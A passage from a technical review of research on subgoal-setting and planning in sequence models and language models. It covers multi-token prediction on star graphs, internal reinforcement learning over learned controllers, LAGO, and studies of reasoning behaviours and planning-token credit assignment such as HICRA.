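*ALPINE* suggests changing the training objective instead. Much of the research on this idea uses a test from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The test uses a star graph, in which several arms lead away from a central start node and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists all the edges, so the model doesn't need to memorise anything. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has a single outgoing edge. The test therefore separates choosing a subgoal (picking the right arm) from execution (following it) unusually well.

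A model trained with ordinary pretraining fails this test. During training, it sees the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next node, so it quickly learns to follow edges and gets very little practice at picking an arm. With two arms, it reaches 50% accuracy, the same as if it chose its subgoal at random and executed it perfectly. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once a model has learned this shortcut, finding the right first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a problem where a partly correct method is no better than guessing.

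In multi-token prediction, a model is trained to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one, but it still writes one token at a time when in use. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested it on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used, and larger models did no better. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. For a smaller star graph, they proved that the network learns to start from the goal and then find the node that leads to it. Working backwards makes the task easy because only one edge leads into the goal.

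The benefit varies a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where it combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Multi-token prediction can still fail when the arms are longer or more numerous. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, found that it couldn't solve star graphs with two arms of length eight, even with four extra tokens. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed with five arms of length five, while a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every path right. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted a node from later in the path into the training text as a stated subgoal. Models trained this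 way could solve graphs with two arms of length ten by first writing their own subgoal.

Zhong and colleagues tried multi-token prediction on the harder problem of joining example paths. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy in the hardest group from 30.8% to 36.1%, and their best variant reached 45.4%. On Blocksworld, with the most training data, plain multi-token prediction did slightly worse than ordinary training (76.3% against 77.9%), while their best variant scored 85.7%. The benefit of a wider network also depended on the training objective. On moderately hard pairs in graphs of 300 nodes, making the network almost three times as wide left accuracy at 56% with ordinary training, but raised it from 50% to 57% when the network was trained to predict one extra token.

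Mahajan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a summary of the rest of the text, since the informative part may lie far beyond the next few tokens. One version predicts which tokens will appear, in any order, and it solved both of their star graphs perfectly. A second version predicts the internal summary of upcoming text made by another language model, which reads from right to left. They pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens to compare this second version with the alternatives. For mathematics and code, the table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, and for the science questions, the percentage answered correctly in a single attempt.

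| Test | Next token | One extra token | Future summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easy (ARC-Easy) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Science questions, hard (ARC-Challenge) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

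The gains are much smaller than on star graphs. In mathematics, where planning ahead should matter, the future summary does about as well as ordinary training. It is slightly behind on one test and ahead on the other by less than the uncertainty. Training with it also takes roughly twice as much computation, because the second model needs training too, and the comparison doesn't give ordinary training extra computation to match. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that models with 7 billion parameters gained nothing on multiple-choice tests from learning to predict one extra token, and did slightly worse with three extra tokens.

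Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that it may help the model "pre-plan" its internal representations, but also gives the simpler reason that every position in the text provides more to learn from. Scores on final answers can't separate these two effects. Mahajan and colleagues found that summary prediction produced more varied answers to mathematics problems than predicting one extra token. They suggest that a model trained this way might be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions that the model tries, but they haven't tested this.

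## Grid worlds and a simulated robot: subgoals inside the network

During reinforcement learning, a language model varies its behaviour one token at a time. If a task needs a new combination of familiar subgoals, random variation in single tokens may almost never produce it, which leaves nothing to reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside the network and used reinforcement learning to choose among those instead. The Google study used small networks that predict movements rather than text.

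### Training on behaviour with unstated subgoals

In the first environment, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured cells in random places. It has to step on certain colours in a fixed order. A wrong colour ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last colour. The colours form four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair is a subgoal (A, B, C or D). In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has a similar task with four colours, each of which is a subgoal. The ant moves by setting the torque on its eight joints.

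Kobayashi and colleagues recorded expert agents visiting three subgoals in a row. They then trained a sequence model from scratch to predict each next action and observation, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The recordings contained no rewards, no subgoal labels and no description of the task.

The test sequences were longer (A, B, C, D, A, B in the grid and all four colours for the ant), and none of their transitions between subgoals appeared in training. For example, in the training tasks A came before C or D but never directly before B. A model that copies the frequencies in its examples will therefore tend to go wrong at every change of subgoal.

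### Reading the current subgoal and setting it

Each layer of the sequence model adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of these numbers, to identify the subgoal that the recorded agent was pursuing. In the grid world, accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network. Guessing among the four subgoals would give 25%. Perfect accuracy is probably impossible, because an agent's first steps towards red may also lead towards green. The probes' confidence rose as the agent's path made its subgoal clearer.

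A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later outputs, although the task requires no planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that signs of future events in a model's activations may just be information that helps with the current word.

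Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations would change the behaviour. They froze the sequence model and learned one matrix U for each subgoal. If e is the residual stream at a chosen layer, the controller replaces it at every step with

e + U · e

and the later layers continue as usual. They trained each matrix on labelled recordings so that the model would predict the actions of an agent pursuing that subgoal. Switching on a matrix then made the model itself head for the subgoal. With the matrices switched on in the right order, the model completed the longer, newly ordered tasks at a high rate. This is evidence about execution only, because the researchers chose every subgoal.

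The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the probes could still detect the subgoal near the output. This is probably because the later layers turn the subgoal into individual movements, so changing it after those layers has little effect on the movements.

### Finding the controllers without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues next added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to discover the controllers from unlabelled recordings. At each step t, its encoder proposes a code z̃, a list of eight numbers. A switching unit then outputs a number β between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the old code to replace:

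z(t) = β · z̃(t) + (1 − β) · z(t−1)

The current code stays when β is near 0, and the new code replaces it when β is near 1. A decoder turns the code into a matrix U, which acts on the frozen sequence model as before.

Training adjusts the metacontroller so that the sequence model predicts the recorded actions more accurately. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that codes drawn at random from that curve will later produce sensible behaviour. During training, the encoder receives the whole recording, including future steps, because the first step alone may not reveal where an agent is heading. The switching unit receives only past steps, so it can still work when the agent is acting on its own.

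The training objective did not require switches to be rare or provide any subgoals. Even so, β settled close to 0 or 1, and the switches coincided almost perfectly with the real changes of subgoal.

The codes were less dependable than the timing. In one test, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that were active when the ant happened to reach blue and applied them in new layouts, 30 steps into an attempt. The ant then reached blue 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition that never occurred in training, a code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. The codes came from random sampling, so better ones probably exist.

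### Reinforcement learning over controllers

For reinforcement learning, a new policy that sees only the past replaces the encoder, and everything else stays frozen. The policy picks a code, and the frozen network acts on it until the switching unit signals a change. The policy then picks the next code. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal reinforcement learning.

Choosing subgoals instead of individual moves helps because there are far fewer sequences to try. Six subgoals, each chosen from four, give 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. If each of the 12 coloured cells on the route takes four moves to reach, the agent makes 48 moves. With four possible directions for each move, there are 4⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible sequences, and only a tiny fraction of them, though more than one, would succeed.

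The count exaggerates the benefit, because a pretrained model doesn't move at random. Its sampled actions completed the test task about once in a million attempts. An agent that picked subgoals at random and executed them perfectly would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, roughly 250 times as often. With 1,024 attempts per batch, that agent would have a success to learn from about every four batches, while the pretrained model would have one about every thousand. Drawing codes at random also doesn't make the subgoal orders in the recordings more likely, because the penalty compares each new code with the same bell curve regardless of what came before.

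Kobayashi and colleagues compared internal reinforcement learning with ordinary reinforcement learning (a version of GRPO) and with their own adaptation of CompILE, a method from 2019. CompILE also divides unlabelled demonstrations into segments, but it works from raw observations instead of a pretrained network's activations. The researchers report the results as learning curves, without exact final rates.

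| Method | Base model while the controllers are learned | What reinforcement learning chooses | Result within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Frozen | A code that lasts until the next switch | High success rate |
| Forced switching | Frozen | A new code at every step | Good start, then no learning |
| Joint training | Trained with the metacontroller | A code that lasts until the next switch | Near zero |
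| CompILE | Trained further | A code for each segment | Near zero |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No controllers | Every action | No learning |

The curves for the ant are relative to an expert that completes only 70% of the test tasks, so a score of 100% would mean completing 70% of them.

Forced switching had a high success rate at the start, when its codes were random, so it had successes to learn from, but it couldn't improve. With a new code at every step, credit for the final reward has to be spread across dozens of decisions instead of a handful. Long-lasting subgoals therefore help with credit assignment as well as with finding the first success.

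Because these parts are frozen, the comparison is close to swapping planners while keeping the executor fixed. The same network carries out the codes before and after training, so the gain must come from the codes. But some of the gain may not come from choosing better colours. Sampled codes steered the ant only weakly, so the policy could also have learned codes for the same colour that the network follows more reliably. Those codes would still count as more useful subgoals.

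The policy also learned only a narrow skill. Each environment had a single test sequence, which the observations didn't specify. The policy found by trial and error which order earned the reward, and could then repeat that order in new layouts. It didn't learn to work out subgoals from the description of a new goal.

### Why the base model has to stay frozen

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the base model and the metacontroller together, the switching unit usually switched only once, at the start. Joint training failed both in the grid world, where the base model started untrained, and with the ant, where it started pretrained.

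A plausible explanation is that an unfrozen base model can learn to follow codes that each stand for a whole route of three subgoals. These codes predict the recordings well but are useless when the subgoals come in a new order. A frozen base model already represents one subgoal at a time, so it is easiest to steer by supplying subgoals one at a time.

Measurements of how much information the codes carried fit this account. When the base model was frozen, a small increase in information sharply reduced the prediction error at the point where the switches began to line up with the subgoals. This sharp drop did not appear with joint training.

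### LAGO: predicting subgoals from an instruction

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, built a system called LAGO that does receive a description of its goal. Its small world model works with a vision network's numerical summary of an image. Given an action, the model predicts the next summary. Given an instruction and a fraction such as 0.4, the same model predicts what the scene should look like 40% of the way through the task. It learned to make this second prediction from 10,000 demonstrations, without using their actions.

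LAGO normally predicts five subgoals, evenly spaced from the current state to the goal. A search procedure samples sequences of ten actions, uses the world model to predict where each leads, and prefers sequences that pass close to the subgoals. LAGO predicts the subgoals again at every planning step, so an early mistake doesn't commit it to a bad route.

The hardest navigation test is Kingdom, a grid world with a new layout in every attempt. The agent follows instructions such as "reach the left of the dragon", and stepping into water ends the attempt. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of LAGO and a policy trained to imitate the actions in the same demonstrations. In the last column, LAGO's world model received waypoints from the true shortest path instead of its own subgoals.

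| Steps to the goal | Imitation | LAGO | LAGO with shortest-path subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 56 | 97 | 100 |
| 10 | 30 | 84 | 98 |
| 14 | 10 | 39 | 76 |
| 18 | 1 | 8 | 39 |

The main result, 84% against 30%, is for the middle distance. At the longest distance, both methods nearly always fail. The comparison with imitation is also weak evidence about subgoals, because LAGO has a world model and a search procedure in addition to subgoals.

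The last column is more informative because it differs from the column before it only in the subgoals. At 14 steps, better subgoals nearly double the success rate. Barbeau and colleagues conclude that subgoal quality is the main bottleneck at the longest distances. Their figures support this at 14 steps but less clearly at 18, where LAGO still fails 61% of the time with shortest-path subgoals. Many of those failures probably come from execution, although waypoints on the shortest path may not be the most useful subgoals for this executor.

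Learning to predict subgoals seems to have improved execution too. Given the same shortest-path subgoals, LAGO's world model succeeded 39% of the time at 18 steps, compared with 15% for a similar model trained only to predict the results of actions.

LAGO also needs several subgoals. At 10 steps, it never succeeded with one subgoal, which is the predicted final state and so only restates the task. It succeeded 18% of the time with two subgoals, 40% with three and 78% with five, although these figures come from few attempts.

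On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, imitation did better than LAGO at the two longest distances (45% against 29%, and 40% against 11%). Barbeau and colleagues suspect that the world model predicts grasping badly.

### How much carries over to language models

The networks in the Google study learned from agents that pursued a few reusable subgoals, one after another. The study shows that predicting actions can recover such subgoals, but ordinary text may not be structured so cleanly. The metacontroller also needed nearly optimal recordings, although the base model tolerated noisy ones. Kobayashi and colleagues leave language models to future work, and no one seems to have tested a large one directly yet. Language models can also write their subgoals as text, which gives reinforcement learning another way to act on them.

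The closest experiments with language models test something different. In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) added a compact set of internal actions to Llama-3.1-8B and applied reinforcement learning to them, but each action influences the next token, so it isn't a subgoal that lasts for many steps. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* proposes internal actions that each stand for several agent steps, mainly to make agents more efficient. In *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored activation changes from successful reasoning and applied them to new problems. This raised average accuracy by 1.9% to 7.5%, but the stored changes don't correspond to identifiable subgoals.

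It is also unclear whether one linear controller at one layer could steer a large language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for a map of the grid in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a linear probe identified 39% of the cells correctly and a nonlinear probe identified 76%. In preliminary tests, changing the activations at a single layer had no effect on the model's actions, but changing them at all layers at once did. There was some sign of a plan, because a small decoder could predict the model's next five actions exactly in 7.3% of cases before the model began to reason, compared with 0.1% by chance.

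Hanna and Ameisen tested how internal planning changes with scale, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Strengthening the internal features for the planned word made "an" more likely in the models that had failed, so those models already had part of the mechanism.

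Longer plans were rare even in the largest model. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before it led up to that rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes lines that lead up to their rhymes, so this limit may not apply to more capable models.

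Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, for the same reason that ordinary training fails on star graphs. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure because the model has to continue from its own choices, but they didn't test this.

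## Number puzzles and mathematics problems: what reinforcement learning does to subgoal-setting

A language model that reasons in text can write down its subgoals, so researchers can count them before and after reinforcement learning. Two studies from 2025 did roughly this, and their results seem to disagree. In one, reinforcement learning made a model state fewer subgoals on a number puzzle. In the other, models came to use a wider range of planning phrases on mathematics problems, and giving those phrases extra weight in training raised most of the models' scores.

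### Two models and one puzzle

In Countdown, a player combines a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. Since 32 is 4 × 8, a good subgoal is to make 8 from the other three numbers, which leads to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Making 28 is a bad subgoal because no combination that uses all of 25, 30 and 3 equals 28, although it looks just as sensible because 28 + 4 is also 32.

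Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on such puzzles. They trained both for 250 steps with the same algorithm (PPO) and the same reward of 1 for a correct answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B ended at about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%.

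To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' reasoning.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Drops an approach after noticing an error | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Verification | Checks an intermediate result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Subgoal-setting | Breaks the problem into manageable steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
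| Backward chaining | Reasons from the target back to the numbers | "To reach the target of 75, we need..." |

"Make 8" and "make 28" would each count as one subgoal here. Backward chaining can also produce subgoals, since one gets 8 by working back from 32.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during training, its backtracking and verification increased, while Llama showed little of any behaviour throughout. Gandhi and colleagues also examined the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It generally showed more of the behaviours than the small Llama, but it still backtracked little and showed every behaviour less often than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. A larger model may therefore state more subgoals, but here the model family mattered more than size. This comparison covers only the models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't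 show whether the larger Llama would have learned Countdown better.

### Teaching the behaviours first

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successes, so it can strengthen only behaviour that appears in them. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used supervised fine-tuning, which they call priming, to try to add the missing behaviours before running the same reinforcement learning.

The researchers made seven priming datasets. For five of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 puzzles under instructions to use only certain behaviours: backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other three in turn, or all four together. The other two were controls, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder tokens matched in length to the solutions that used all four behaviours. If the placeholders had helped, longer outputs alone could have explained the benefit of priming.

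Neither control helped Llama, which stayed at about 30% to 35%. Priming with the behaviours improved it substantially, and it then matched or exceeded Qwen. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it already had.

An eighth dataset contained all four behaviours but only wrong answers, and Llama did just as well after priming on it. The priming must therefore have taught a way of working, not correct solutions. The examples could teach Llama to propose subgoals without teaching it which ones to propose, so reinforcement learning would have to sort the good ones from the bad.

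The priming examples were all Countdown puzzles, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the pretraining. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to find documents that showed the behaviours in OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare in a random sample of the collection. They had the same model rewrite the documents it found as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama performed about as well as Qwen, while a control trained on the same amount of text containing few of the behaviours improved only a little.

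Qwen-2.5-32B was instructed to make sure that the behaviours appeared when it rewrote the first set, but not when it rewrote the control. Some of the behaviours may therefore have come from Qwen rather than from the web pages, which weakens this evidence about natural text.

### Why stated subgoals became rarer

After Llama was primed with all four behaviours, it used more backtracking and verification as reinforcement learning went on, and less subgoal-setting and backward chaining. But when the priming combined backtracking with only subgoal-setting or only backward chaining, the added behaviour persisted through training.

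This suggests that subgoal-setting was replaced by something that worked better in Countdown, not that it did harm. But its persistence doesn't prove that it helped. If nearly every attempt states a subgoal, successful and failed attempts don't differ in this respect, so training is unlikely to change the habit. The experiment also had no dataset with subgoal-setting alone, so it can't show whether Llama could have learned from subgoals without backtracking.

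Countdown also has few enough possible expressions that a model has a fair chance of finding the answer by writing and checking one candidate after another. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, count at most 108 essentially different expressions for three numbers and 2,304 for four. Gandhi and colleagues limited each training attempt to 1,024 tokens, so announcing a plan left fewer tokens for trying candidates.

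The standard method for generating the puzzles further favours search. Park and colleagues found that it produces puzzles whose solutions use mostly addition and subtraction, because multiplying or dividing random numbers seldom gives a whole number in the permitted range. Of the 114 possible solution patterns for three or four numbers, 18 never appeared in a sample of 10,000 puzzles from one common dataset. Gandhi and colleagues generated their puzzles using the same general method.

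The number of stated subgoals could also fall partly because a model stops writing some of them down but still pursues them. Late in its training, Qwen similarly stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but it kept trying candidates until one worked, so it was evidently still checking them.

### Later experiments with priming

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on Countdown with the same two models. They primed some models with reasoning written as a conversation between several points of view, and others with a monologue. The models primed with conversations improved faster, especially early in training. This supports the general finding that priming affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. Some of the benefit may, however, come from a style in which the model questions itself rather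 than from the four behaviours themselves.

Park and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether Llama needs subgoals in its examples. Their Llama models also failed to learn Countdown properly. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on examples that contained no subgoals, just a few random expressions marked "(Incorrect)" followed by the right one marked "(Correct)". After only 50 fine-tuning updates, reinforcement learning worked much as it did for Qwen. Park and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as a lesson in formatting, but the examples also demonstrated trying and checking.

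Fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning is useful if it leaves the model room to explore. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found that fine-tuning on conventional worked solutions quickly raised a model's mathematics scores but then limited its exploration during reinforcement learning, and its final performance was worse.

### Subgoals that appear only in the answer

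Counting phrases misses any subgoal that a model doesn't state. Park and colleagues therefore analysed the structure of the final expressions. The answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 has the pattern (A + B − C) × D, and its last operation splits the puzzle into making 8 and multiplying by 4. The pattern shows how the model split the puzzle, regardless of what it wrote along the way.

They built a training set with a much more even mix of patterns and trained Qwen-2.5 models on it with GRPO. In one experiment, they removed every puzzle built on A/B + C or any of 14 related patterns. They then compared how often the base and trained models used these patterns, both overall and in puzzles that called for them. Each model made 1,024 attempts at every test puzzle.

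| Pattern absent from training | Before: in matching puzzles / all uses | After: in matching puzzles / all uses |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 / 1,335 | 5,631 / 5,705 |
| A × B + C/D | 32 / 919 | 6,570 / 9,728 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 / 18 | 619 / 2,445 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 / 11,018 | 269 / 6,358 |

The base model could already write expressions of most of these forms, but it almost never used them where they would work. After training, it used some of them in the right places most of the time. This is better evidence of improved choice than a rise in accuracy would be, because writing the expressions wasn't the difficulty. But the improvement varied greatly between patterns, as the last row shows. The trained model may also have tried several patterns in its reasoning before settling on one, so the result could come from a better search rather than a better first choice.

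Some ways of splitting a puzzle remained harder than others. Park and colleagues measured precision, the share of correct answers among those a model wrote in a given pattern. For four-number answers whose last operation is a division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's precision was 88% with two numbers on each side of the division, 77% with three on the left, and 61% with three on the right. In an answer like 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24, the model has to write "8/" before the difficult part, so it commits to a subgoal before showing that it can reach it.

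If this explanation is right, the gap between left and right should shrink when the operation always comes first, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). When Park and colleagues retrained a model to write answers this way, the gap mostly disappeared. Larger models had a smaller gap in the ordinary notation too, but their results varied too much between runs to tell how much of the reduction was due to size.

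Model size made only a modest difference on longer puzzles. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters solved 68%, 68% and 75% of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. The smallest model solved 33% after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers without reasoning. But this isn't a fair test of learning from good plans, because the only examples with reasoning that Park and colleagues used contained deliberately random attempts.

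### Planning phrases in mathematics

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems, where listing all possible solutions is rarely practical. They wanted to separate the words that direct a solution from those that carry it out, without labelling them by hand.

Wang and colleagues began with phrases of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions. A language model turned each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm grouped phrases with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, reasoning that a phrase like "let's consider the case" fits many more problems than a particular calculation does. They counted every token in the kept phrases as a planning token and every other token as an execution token.

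They tracked both kinds during reinforcement learning in eight models, some of which also read images, and described two overlapping phases. In the first, the models quickly became more confident in their execution tokens, which suggests they were learning to calculate reliably. In the second, they used a wider range of planning phrases, and their answers grew longer and more accurate. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models.

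The measure of range is the entropy of the phrases:

H = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of all planning phrases that are phrase k. A model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. One that uses a single phrase 97% of the time and three others 1% each has an entropy of 0.24 bits. A rise in entropy means the model's phrases have become more varied, which could reflect new strategies or just a richer vocabulary. Entropy doesn't measure whether the strategies are good.

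A more serious problem is that the published list of phrases isn't limited to planning. It includes "first need to", "the plan is to" and "break down the problem", which often introduce subgoals, but also "let's double-check", "that was a mistake", "wait", "but", "so" and "okay". Wang and colleagues found that their curves hardly changed when they removed a random 30% of the phrases, but this can't show that the list is about planning.

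Even when a phrase introduces a subgoal, the method doesn't capture the subgoal's content. In "we first need to make 8", the words "first need to" are planning tokens and "make 8" counts as execution, so "we first need to make 28" has the same planning tokens.

### Giving planning phrases more weight

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Wang and colleagues' method, HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment), changes this for planning tokens. If A is an attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, the new advantage is

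A′ = A + α · |A| for planning tokens

A′ = A for all other tokens

with α = 0.2 in their experiments. Planning tokens thus get 20% more credit when an attempt succeeds and 20% less blame when it fails. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the advantages are as follows.

| | Execution tokens | Planning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| Failed attempt | −0.25 | −0.20 |

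HICRA's formula favours planning phrases even if they make no difference to the outcome. Suppose "let's see" appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures, which is half of each. Under GRPO its advantages add up to 0.75 − 3 · 0.25 = 0, so training makes the phrase neither more nor less common. Under HICRA they add up to 0.90 − 3 · 0.20 = +0.30, so the phrase becomes more common. We can therefore judge whether the extra weight helped only from the scores, because planning phrases can become more numerous or varied without any improvement in planning.

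The table gives the percentage of problems solved after GRPO and after HICRA. AIME is a difficult competition for school students, and MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 68.5 | 60.0 | 96.2 | 72.7 |
| | HICRA | 73.1 | 65.1 | 97.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 24.9 | 23.8 | 83.0 | 45.8 |
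| | HICRA | 31.0 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GRPO | 16.3 | 11.4 | 77.6 | 41.9 |
| | HICRA | 18.8 | 14.8 | 80.2 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 8.9 | 0.5 | 53.0 | 20.3 |
| | HICRA | 8.3 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 21.2 |

HICRA was better in most comparisons using the Qwen models, typically by two to six points. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the individual gains are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA's scores on all four of these tests are identical to those listed for another training method, ORZ, which could be a copying error. If the scores are correct, HICRA had no advantage over ORZ on these tests.

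A comparison with entropy regularisation, which rewards variation in all tokens, gives some support to the idea behind HICRA. Entropy regularisation made word choice more varied but reached only 57.4% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, far below GRPO. This fits the grid-world experiments, where varying whole subgoals was much more productive than varying single moves. A more convincing control would give HICRA's bonus to an equal number of arbitrary words, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

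On Llama the two methods did about equally well. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that exploring strategies doesn't help a model that can't carry them out, so a strategy's usefulness again depends on the model executing it. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B also never moved on to a wider range of planning phrases during ordinary reinforcement learning, and its performance eventually fell. A version of Llama that had first learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning explored from the start. Like Gandhi and colleagues, the study found that a Llama model did better if it had seen suitable reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

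HICRA has little independent support so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, accepts the two-phase account and considers it highly relevant to agents, but doesn't test it. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) did test HICRA, on geometry problems. HICRA did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning and completely solved 24.3% of the problems, compared with 31.7% for the paper's own method. That method adjusts each token's advantage according to how much the token's probability changes when the model has auxiliary clues, so it doesn't need a list of phrases. The comparison doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' results, because it covers only one kind of problem, which the paper's own method was designed for.

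### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the studies count. Wang and colleagues count "Let's try a different approach" as a planning phrase. Gandhi and colleagues would count it as backtracking, and so would the classifier in *Apriel-Reasoner*, which separates dropping a failed line of reasoning from announcing a sub-problem. The phrase isn't a subgoal, because it doesn't name anything to aim for. If a model backtracked and verified more but stated fewer subgoals, Wang and colleagues would still count more planning phrases, so both studies could be describing the same change.

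Such phrases may still matter. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing uncertainty, including backtracking, strongly influenced a model's final answer, as did planning sentences. Knowing when to give up on a subgoal is valuable, but it is a different skill from choosing a good one.

The task probably explains some of the difference too. Zeng and colleagues applied Gandhi and colleagues' categories to mathematics, replacing backward chaining with enumeration (trying cases one by one). They trained ten base models with GRPO and had GPT-4o judge whether each response showed each behaviour. In the two smallest models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, the share of responses with subgoal-setting rose four- to fivefold. So reinforcement learning can greatly increase stated subgoals in a weak model rather than suppress them.

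In models that already reasoned step by step, the share of responses containing a subgoal changed little, but scores still improved. Average accuracy rose by about 15 points in Qwen-2.5-7B and 16 in Qwen-2.5-32B, compared with 9 and 18 in the two models that learned to set subgoals. Evidently, a model can improve a lot without stating subgoals more often. The share also can't rise much once nearly every response contains a subgoal, even if the subgoals themselves get better.

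Zeng and colleagues warn that keywords are only weakly related to the behaviours they are supposed to indicate, which is a reason to be cautious about lists of planning phrases. Their method evaluates the whole response, but not whether a subgoal was any good. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses the same method to track subgoal-setting during training, so it has the same limitation.

### Planning and execution graded separately

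Wang and colleagues' one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on their phrases comes from GPT-4o, which read failed attempts and chose the main cause of each failure. Planning and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors, which didn't fall at all in Qwen2.5-7B-Base. This suggests that training improved the models' choices more than their execution. But the planning category also includes conceptual errors, and GPT-4o had to choose a single cause even when an attempt contained several mistakes.

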